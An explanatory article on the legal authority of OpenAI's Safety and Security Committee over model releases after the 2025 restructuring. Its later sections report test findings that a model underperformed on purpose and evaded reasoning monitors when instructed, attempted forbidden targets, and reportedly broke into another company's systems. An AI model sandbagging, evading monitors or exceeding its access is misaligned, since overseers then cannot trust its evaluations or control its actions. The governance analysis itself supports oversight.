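# The authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee under the October 2025 restructuring

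## OpenAI's two entities and the origins of the committee

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is a nonprofit that controls a for-profit company. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation (the foundation) since October 2025. The company, OpenAI Group PBC, develops and sells OpenAI's models. The Safety and Security Committee (the committee) is part of the foundation's board. Its members oversee safety and security in the development and release of the models, and they have the authority to require safeguards and to halt a release.

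This arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a restructuring (the recapitalization) that turned its old for-profit arm into a corporation with ordinary stock. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, reviewed the deal and set conditions. In a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025 (the California memorandum), the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object as long as OpenAI kept to a list of commitments. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement) a day later on much the same commitments. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes them.

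### A charity with a business under it

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a research lab. It incorporated in Delaware that month as a nonprofit non-stock corporation, which has no shares. The nonprofit can earn money, but it has no owners to pay profits to, and its directors must use what it has for the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. That purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people do.

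Donations fell far short of what OpenAI expected AGI to cost. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) put the cash it had raised as a charity at $137 million and its 2019 estimate of the cost of AGI at around $10 billion. In 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees could earn returns from it up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board had full control of the subsidiary, including the choice of its chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors left.

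Corporate directors owe *fiduciary duties*, which are legal duties to act in the interest of others. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI entities, has two main ones: loyalty (directors may not put their own interests first) and care (they must inform themselves properly before deciding). Directors of an ordinary company owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, but under the terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General, the foundation's directors owe them to the foundation, the mission and the public beneficiaries. Those beneficiaries are all of humanity, who cannot all appear in court, so under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them.

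A *public benefit corporation* (the "PBC" in the company's name) is a for-profit corporation whose certificate names a public benefit. Its directors must balance stockholders' returns against that benefit and the interests of the people the business affects. They can therefore favor a public goal even where this hurts sales or profits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. But the form allows directors to do much more for the public than it requires. If they balance these interests badly, only stockholders have any recourse, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). (Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring; a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups signed the statement.) OpenAI's company differs from the standard form in that its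 directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

The remaining piece is the *special share class*. A corporation can issue several classes of stock and give each different rights. Founders often keep a class with extra power over the board so that they stay in charge after outside investors have bought most of the value of the business. OpenAI gave its nonprofit similar control through the company's Class N shares, which only the foundation holds and which carry the right to appoint and remove directors. Safety may not have been the only motive. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

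### Who owns what, and who appoints whom

When the recapitalization closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at approximately $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them now own the same ordinary stock, without profit caps. Altman reportedly took no equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

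The foundation also holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive more stock later. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, the foundation gets additional shares, with the number depending on how far the price has passed that mark. OpenAI called the potential additional stake significant but didn't say how many shares it would include. A later tax filing showed that the foundation had about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares (presumably the warrant), according to the New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation had begun that year with about $14 million on hand.

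It is hard to tell whether the nonprofit came out ahead financially. Press reports in 2023 put its earlier stake at only about 2 percent, but that stake came with a right to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI never disclosed the caps in full. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's large reward for fast growth might bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. The money would go to a charity and not to the directors, so the incentive is weaker than a personal stake, but the committee's members owe duties to that charity.

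The foundation controls the company through its Class N shares, since a 26 percent stake wouldn't normally be enough for control. Under the California memorandum, as long as the foundation holds those shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. Only the foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. The company needs the foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or, with narrow exceptions, to create any other stock that votes on directors.

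The foundation could therefore sell its entire 26 percent and still choose the company's board. Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, presented this as something prospective investors should know. By then, OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, in June 2026, but had not settled on a date, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

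The foundation's equity also matters to its control, because the company's other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain, citing the certificate that the company filed in Delaware, reports that removal requires a two-thirds vote of stockholders and that the other stockholders can remove at most one-third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining stock would have to vote for it. Even then, the foundation would get to fill the empty seats. The required percentage would fall, however, if the foundation sold its shares or if new share issues diluted them.

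The foundation's board appoints the company's board, which oversees the management that runs the business. At closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's earlier position as "management-level" control, which it no longer has. It now has the power to appoint directors, a veto over a short list of structural matters, such as a sale of the company or a change to its stated mission, and a right to approve or refuse the company's actions on safety and security. The committee exercises that last right. If the foundation objects to a model release, it can therefore intervene through the committee without replacing the company's directors.

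### The committee before the restructuring

The committee predates this structure by about a year and a half. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, as the company was beginning to train its next frontier model. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led OpenAI's work on controlling highly capable AI, had just left. Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported.

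At first the committee had no meaningful independence from management. Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board, led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI technical and policy staff also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the organization whose safety practices they were assessing. Fortune wrote at the time that Altman's seat could draw scrutiny, given what Leike had said. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June when he became a director.

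The committee could only make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Its first assignment was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's processes and safeguards. The board would then review its recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted.

OpenAI published the results on 16 September 2024 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The most consequential was a change to the committee itself, which became an "independent Board oversight committee" with four members. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Taylor, Altman and the five staff members were no longer listed. OpenAI did not comment on Altman's absence in the post, but Morris (2024) made it the headline of *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety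 board*.

The new committee also got more to do:

- Company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major model releases, and it would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release.
- It would approve a new integrated safety framework, with defined criteria for when a model was fit to launch.
- Together with the full board, it would oversee launches, with the power to hold a model back until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

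OpenAI added that the committee had already reviewed the safety criteria and evaluation results for o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

The last item in that list leaves some doubt about who could delay a release. OpenAI gave this power to the committee "along with the full board", which still included Altman. This could mean that either body could delay a release on its own, or that they had to act jointly. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the board. Neither text is a legal instrument. The legal basis was a written consent of the nonprofit's board dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement, and OpenAI had not made it public when the recapitalization closed.

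### The restructuring, from December 2024 to October 2025

While OpenAI was strengthening the committee, it was also planning a restructuring that could have left the committee with very little to oversee. Attorney General Jennings of Delaware opened a review on 9 October 2024, after learning that OpenAI meant to convert to a for-profit. OpenAI set out the plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

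OpenAI mainly argued that it needed more capital than it had ever expected, and that investors at that scale wanted conventional stock and a less unusual structure. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. Critics thought this restriction was close to the whole point of the structure. OpenAI did not mention the committee in the December post. The committee belonged to the nonprofit's board, and under this plan the nonprofit would have been a minority stockholder with a grants program, so the committee would have had to move to the company or lose its authority over releases.

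Former staff were among those who objected. Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI, warned that a well-funded nonprofit alongside the company would leave it too free to become a normal company, and Leike called the proposed charitable work much less ambitious than the original mission, as The Decoder reported. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made a legal case. It argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI, and that nonprofit control was so central to this purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

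On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation and become a large stockholder in it. *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Jennings's office has said more bluntly that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

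This didn't satisfy the campaign, which replied a week later and identified a gap that matters for the committee. The May announcement's reference to "control" left largely open what the company's directors would have to put first. The operating agreement of the old for-profit bound those in charge to advance the mission above all else. Directors of a public benefit corporation have no such primary duty by default, so even if the nonprofit could appoint all of them, they would be free to trade the mission off against returns. Not For Private Gain argued that only a special provision in the company's certificate of incorporation could prevent this.

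In September, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the company's charter and governance would establish that the mission must always guide safety decisions. This priority applied only to safety decisions, and the final terms kept that limit. Taylor also put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion and mentioned a non-binding agreement with Microsoft on the new structure.

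OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. By then Jennings's office had hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze it. The two attorneys general agreed to it, with conditions, on 27 and 28 October, and the deal closed on 28 October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of its talks with the attorneys general, and announced that the foundation would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and technical work on AI resilience.

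Not For Private Gain judged the outcome still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December plan, and singled out the nonprofit's approval rights over safety and security decisions as the most important change. After the deal, the committee was part of the nonprofit, and Kolter still chaired it. SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes it as a four-person panel.

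## The committee's legal place and its approval right over the company

Every committee member is a director of the foundation and serves on the committee as a nonprofit director, with duties to the mission and the public but not to the company's stockholders. The company's board can't dissolve the committee or replace its members, because the committee belongs to the foundation, a separate corporation. Only the foundation's board can do either, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

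This placement also keeps the committee under the authority of the two attorneys general, who supervise charities but have no comparable authority over an ordinary business. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and specified that OpenAI would not move it to the company.

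Belonging to the foundation doesn't by itself give the committee any power over the company. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, a corporation's own board directs its business unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A parent normally controls a subsidiary by choosing and replacing its directors. Neither the parent nor a committee of its board can simply give orders to the subsidiary's staff. If the committee told the company to hold back a model and had no other source of authority, the company's managers could legally treat this as advice.

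Before October 2025, the nonprofit's board could give a committee authority over any part of OpenAI's business because the nonprofit controlled the business at the management level. The recapitalization put a second board between the committee and the business, so the committee needed a new legal basis for its authority.

OpenAI agreed by contract to give the committee an approval right. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the Delaware General Corporation Law has expressly allowed a corporation to promise a stockholder that it won't take specified actions without the approval of another person or body. The foundation is a stockholder of the company, so an approval right for its committee fits this provision well.

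### The consent, the contract and the agreements with the states

The oldest document behind the committee's authority is the Unanimous Written Consent of 15 September 2024. A written consent lets a board act without a meeting if every director agrees. Altman was a director at the time, so he must have agreed to this one, a day before OpenAI announced a committee that no longer included him.

The consent that defines the committee's remit is an internal act of the nonprofit, in which the board delegated some of its powers to a few of its members. It binds the committee and the rest of the foundation until the board changes it. It can't by itself bind OpenAI Group PBC, a separate corporation that didn't exist in September 2024.

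Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the authorities that the consent granted and adds that the foundation and the new company "will enter a contractual agreement" giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The approval right binds the company through this contract. A board committee isn't a legal person and can't hold contract rights, so the foundation presumably holds the right and the committee exercises it. If the company ignored a refusal, the foundation would have to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors.

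The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the foundation, whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc. The company is not a party, although the memorandum uses "OpenAI" to mean the foundation and its subsidiaries together. A deputy general counsel at one of those subsidiaries signed on the foundation's behalf. The foundation therefore has a duty to California to maintain the committee and make the contract, but the memorandum doesn't directly give the committee a right against the company.

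Paragraph 7 of the Delaware statement is the counterpart to California's paragraph 9. Not For Private Gain cites both paragraphs for the consent and for the approval right. Delaware's press release describes the committee's place and remit but doesn't mention the contract that the committee's power over the company depends on.

### What the wording covers

The memorandum quotes only one phrase of the consent. That phrase makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", as far as these concern "model development and deployment".

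"Overseeing and reviewing" would be a weak basis for stopping anything. An audit committee oversees and reviews a company's accounts without necessarily approving each payment. "Processes and practices" also suggests how OpenAI tests and secures its models, more than any individual decision. But in the memorandum the phrase follows the word "including", so the consent must grant other authorities too. The power to halt releases, which OpenAI agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have", is presumably one of them.

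The contract should go further, because it is supposed to cover "actions" and to require approval. But the memorandum's description of this right is ambiguous. An "effective" approval right might be one that has to work in practice, or it might be something that amounts to an approval right without formally being one, such as a settled understanding that management won't launch a model over the committee's objection. The right applies to actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which most naturally refers to the phrase from the consent. On that reading, the committee's approval is needed only for actions connected with developing and deploying models.

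The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but the memorandum doesn't describe that practice. The best public evidence is the September 2024 post in which OpenAI announced the committee's authority to delay releases. That authority looks more like a veto than a requirement for approval, since a launch would apparently go ahead unless someone stopped it. The difference is important when the committee is short of time or information, because it would have to notice a problem before it could use a veto, whereas if its approval were required it could hold up a launch until it was satisfied.

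There is some evidence that practice had moved toward approval. Testifying in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter spoke of the committee asking for more data "prior to final review" of a model, according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). This suggests that the committee routinely reviews models before launch, but it doesn't establish that a launch needs the committee's formal approval or that these reviews were already routine in October 2025.

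Past practice is also a problematic standard because the September 2024 post gave the authority to the committee "along with the full board". If the two had to act jointly, the company could argue that a refusal by the committee alone isn't enough. That would weaken the committee considerably, given how much the two companies' boards overlap. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum weakens this argument, at least for halting releases, because it gives that authority to the committee and doesn't mention the board.

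Past practice also gives little guidance on new kinds of decision. The committee had been independent for only about thirteen months when the deal closed. If the company does something new in 2026, there will be no earlier practice to compare it with, and it's unclear whether past practice sets only a minimum for the committee's authority or also a limit on it.

The phrase "controlled affiliates" is easier to interpret. It includes the company, which the foundation controls through the Class N shares. If the foundation ever gave up those shares, the company might stop being a controlled affiliate and the consent might no longer cover it, whatever happened to the contract. The quoted text doesn't cover products that Microsoft builds using its own rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, because the foundation doesn't control Microsoft.

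OpenAI's public descriptions don't resolve much of this. Its structure page describes the committee as "providing governance over the safety and security practices of all of OpenAI". The OpenAI Foundation used almost the same words in September 2026, when it announced that alignment researcher Paul Christiano was joining the committee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) described the role as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI". These descriptions give the committee a broad scope, but "governance" and "overseeing" could mean anything from regular briefings to a veto. They also can't add terms to the California memorandum, which has a clause excluding any understanding outside its text.

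Outside commentators have described the power more firmly. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the attorney Tyler Whitmer, presents the committee's four members as able to block model releases. Whitmer also signed the Not For Private Gain analysis from the same month, which found that the committee's powers appeared broad but were "not fully defined in the agreement". Both can be right, because the agreements are fairly clear about releases but much less clear about everything else.

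### Three tests of "safety and security"

Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's summary defines "safety and security". In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter, the committee's chair, described the committee's subject as "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, and not only existential threats. This is good evidence of how he sees the job, but it doesn't establish what the company has to submit for approval.

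Suppose that OpenAI wants to release a new model that is much better than its predecessors at finding security flaws in software. The text clearly lets the committee require safeguards or halt the release, because releasing a model is deployment and the risk is one of safety and security. The committee can do this even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, so OpenAI can't defeat an objection just by showing that it followed its Preparedness Framework.

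It is harder to tell whether the approval right covers smaller releases. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on "major model releases", and past practice is part of the standard for the approval right, but someone has to decide whether an update to an existing model is major. If the company decides, it also in effect controls how often the committee can use its right. The Preparedness Framework doesn't help, because as of September 2026 OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025, and it still didn't reflect the split between foundation and company.

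California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called "protecting our kids" the top priority when he announced the deal, Claims Journal (2026) reported. In paragraph 12 of the memorandum, OpenAI promises to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teens and others. It has since launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, in August 2026. It has also faced lawsuits alleging that its protections for minors are inadequate, including one that Florida's attorney general filed in June 2026, according to Not For Private Gain.

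Teen safety seems to fit more naturally within the committee's remit than outside it. One could infer that management handles it separately, because paragraph 12 puts the obligation on OpenAI as a whole and doesn't mention the committee. But paragraph 12 refers to teen risks arising from "the development and deployment of AI", which is very close to the consent's own phrase. The power to require safeguards also applies to "AI systems" as well as models, and a chatbot for teenagers is an AI system on any ordinary reading.

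An approval right lets the committee refuse something the company wants to do, such as launching a companion chatbot for teenagers or removing a parental control. If the company never builds a parental control, there may be no action to refuse, and the committee would have to rely on its separate authority to require safeguards. The memorandum describes that authority in general terms and gives the halting of releases as its only example, so it's uncertain how far the committee could go in ordering a new feature for a product already on the market.

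In late February 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, hours after President Trump ordered an end to contracts with its rival Anthropic. Not For Private Gain asked in September whether the committee had reviewed the contract or had any input into it.

The company could reasonably argue from the text that it didn't need the committee's approval, because a contract with a customer is not a model release. If the company sells access to a model the committee has already reviewed, the committee might have nothing new to assess about the model. "Security" also doesn't clearly mean national security. OpenAI's September 2024 post on its security measures dealt with protecting its own research, infrastructure and products from attack.

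A reasonable counterargument is that supplying a model for military use is a form of deployment, and the same model can carry quite different risks depending on who uses it and for what. If a contract changed a model's safeguards or limited OpenAI's ability to monitor its use, those terms would directly affect the company's safety practices. The committee would then have a strong claim to approve at least those terms, even if price and duration were outside its authority.

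Paragraph 8 of the memorandum, which contains the mission-only duty for the company's directors, also gives some support to a broad reading. Under it, safety and security issues include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that role. So if the committee took up the Pentagon contract, the company's directors would have difficulty dismissing the contract as purely commercial. But the paragraph doesn't oblige the company to bring the contract to the committee, and the committee can't take up a deal that it learns about only after the deal is in the news.

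### Two unpublished documents

The full consent and the contract would probably settle several of these questions, but neither was public in September 2026. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the consent immediately, and ten months later it was still asking for it, along with the contract. It rated OpenAI only "presumed compliant" on the committee's placement and approval right, because OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it remained in place. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the deal's first year, says the committee "technically exists on paper".

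California is better placed. OpenAI has to give the contract to the attorney general promptly, along with any material amendments, so the state should be able to check whether the company follows it. Everyone else has to work from a few quoted phrases, and can't tell:

- whether a launch needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects;
- whether the company or the committee decides if something is a safety and security matter;
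- which decisions the company has to submit, and how far in advance;
- whether the foundation's full board can overrule the committee;
- what the foundation can do if the company goes ahead without approval.

This makes it hard to judge the company's conduct even when the facts are known. If it turned out that the committee never saw the Pentagon contract, the company might have breached the approval right, or the right might never have covered customer deals. An outsider could not tell which. Section 122(18) deals with actions "specified in the contract", so if OpenAI relied on that section, the contract granting the approval right should describe what needs approval more precisely than anything the states have published.

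Not For Private Gain has urged OpenAI to disclose the relevant language in its first annual report on progress toward the mission. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, Wehner reported, and the listing might also make the contract public. US securities rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts as exhibits when the registration becomes public, although it can redact parts of them. A contract that lets another organization's committee block the company's main products would probably count as material. The consent is less likely to become public this way because it is a resolution of the foundation's board, not a company contract.

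## The power to delay or halt a release

Paragraph 11 of the California memorandum deals mostly with releases and is the clearest public text on the committee's power. As the California Attorney General recorded it, the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting the release of a model or an AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

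Paragraph 11 doesn't require the committee to find that a model is dangerous, to give reasons or to decide by a deadline. The power to halt a release goes further than the power to delay one, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. A halt could be permanent, while a delay ends once the company fixes the problem.

Smaller measures are probably more useful to the committee most of the time. It could, for example, ask for another month of testing or allow a launch only to vetted customers. Because the memorandum doesn't list which measures count as mitigation, the committee has a lot of choice, but the company also has some room to argue that a particular demand doesn't qualify.

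It's less clear whether the committee can withdraw a model that is already on the market. "Up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the most severe measure available, and taking a model away from paying customers is arguably more severe. But the company keeps running a model after releasing it, so the release could be considered ongoing, and the committee could still halt it.

### Why the thresholds don't limit the committee

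The "applicable risk thresholds" are presumably those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of the three kinds of dangerous capability it tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

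Even a Critical rating doesn't prohibit a release. The framework permits a release if the model is below High, or if it is above High and the company considers its safeguards good enough. The company judges both the model's rating and its safeguards, under a policy that it wrote and can change. If the committee couldn't halt a release that met the framework, the company could reduce the committee's power just by raising a threshold.

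The ratings also depend on tests that can easily mislead. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for a model it released in September 2026, reports a test of 60 questions about the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63 percent, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score was 90 percent. OpenAI relied on the higher, more cautious figure, but the choice of scoring method determined whether the model was above or below the threshold.

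A model might also underperform on purpose. When testers told Astra to do this and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases in one test. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it does so unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to underperform covertly. A score just below a threshold is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

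Some risks have no threshold. The Associated Press interview with Kolter, published in Fortune, gives the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. Such a chatbot could be below High in all three categories.

A hypothetical case shows how the power might work near a threshold. Suppose OpenAI tests a new model for Critical cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working exploits for them without human help. The new model can do nearly all of this, but it usually gets stuck once and needs a hint from an expert, so the testers rate it High. Its safeguards meet the standard for High, so the company's internal advisers recommend releasing it, and management agrees.

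The committee looks at the same results and worries that a competent attacker could supply the hint in ten minutes, in which case the model would give that attacker almost everything a Critical model would. It tells the company to hold the model until its safeguards are strong enough for a Critical rating, or to launch it without its strongest cyber features. The company can reply that useful hints are much harder to come up with than the committee thinks. But because of paragraph 11, it can't reply that the model is below the threshold and therefore outside the committee's authority.

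### From evaluation to final review

No public document lays out a complete release decision under the new structure, but one can piece together most of the sequence.

The process starts with capability evaluations. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments, and outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security Institute also examined the model. There is some doubt about who now does this work inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

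The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework also makes the group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The committee then "provides oversight of these decisions", and is the only body in the sequence outside the company's management.

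| Step | What the documents establish | What is inferred or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability evaluations | Staff and outside testers measure the model, and the company publishes many of the results | Whether the committee gets full results or a summary |
| Safety Advisory Group | It recommends the level and type of safeguards | Whether the committee hears about disagreements within the group |
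| Leadership's decision | Leadership approves or rejects the recommendations | Whether its approval is provisional until the committee has finished |
| Committee's review | The committee oversees these decisions and can halt a release | Whether it reviews every launch, and whether it votes |

The framework's wording would allow the committee to review leadership's decisions after a launch. The main evidence that it reviews them before a launch is Kolter's mention of a "final review".

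The April 2025 framework predates the recapitalization and doesn't mention the committee's power, in paragraph 11, to stop a model that has passed. Someone who read only the framework would conclude that leadership decides and the committee supervises. This omission doesn't weaken the committee's authority under the memorandum, but the staff who prepare a release presumably work from the framework and might not plan for the possibility that the committee will stop it.

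In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework after its models broke into another company's systems and Astra approached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring alone would add about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the revision by mid-November. On 10 November, the newest posts on its *Safety* news page covered a tool for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and protections for teenagers. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls from training to deployment, but this was a separate article, not a new version of the framework.

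OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Not For Private Gain considers the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. By its account, the Frontier Governance Framework:

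- leaves out the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches Critical;
- doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group its decision-making role;
- makes outside input optional;
- applies largely to models that the company deploys externally.

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* presents the two frameworks as complementary, with the older one going beyond current legal requirements in places. A company would understandably not want to turn every voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But as a result, SB 53 might well impose no penalty if leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group and released a model anyway. The committee would be the main check, and its power doesn't depend on either framework.

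### Kolter's testimony

Most of what is known about the committee's use of this power comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had also delayed a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also testified that there had been no pushback when the committee exercised its authority.

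Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee affects when models come out, because he was under oath and described a pattern rather than a single incident. The data requests also support this, since a request for data can delay a launch only if the company is willing to wait for the answer. But the testimony also helped OpenAI, because a nonprofit committee with real power over releases made the restructuring easier to defend.

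The quoted testimony doesn't identify the two models or give the dates, reasons or length of the delays. It also doesn't establish whether the company changed either model before releasing it. A week's delay to finish paperwork and a three-month delay to rebuild a safeguard would both fit Kolter's description.

Without dates, the testimony is hard to connect to the October 2025 agreements. By May 2026, the committee had held the power to delay releases for about twenty months, only the last six and a half of which came after the recapitalization. Both formal requests could have come before it, in which case they would be evidence about the old structure.

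Paragraph 11 lets the committee *require* a measure, but Kolter spoke of having *requested* a delay. He may have been describing an order politely, or the company may have agreed to a request, so that the committee never had to invoke its formal authority. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "compliant" with paragraph 11 based on this testimony. That seems a bit generous, because a company that accepts short delays without complaint might still resist a halt.

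### The release of Astra

Astra is, by OpenAI's own ratings, the most dangerous model the company is known to have released. OpenAI released it four months after Kolter testified. On 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported that a significant number of training and evaluation workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

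On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. In tests, the model had chained exploits to escape a hardened web browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced the possible rating.

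OpenAI argued for the release by saying that Astra was better protected and better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In simulated tests with tempting targets that the models were supposed to leave alone, Sol tried to access them 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

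There were also reasons to wait. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder math problems than Sol without writing out any reasoning, which matters because many of the monitors work by reading that reasoning. The institute didn't have time to complete its tests of how easy Astra is to monitor when it works as an agent. A committee inclined to ask for more data could have asked for those tests to be completed.

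It also had no fixed standard to check the safeguards against. The April 2025 framework doesn't specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Just before the release, Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising Astra's protections as they were needed. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but without a published standard, this was mostly a matter of judgment. A second opinion from the committee should be especially valuable in such a case.

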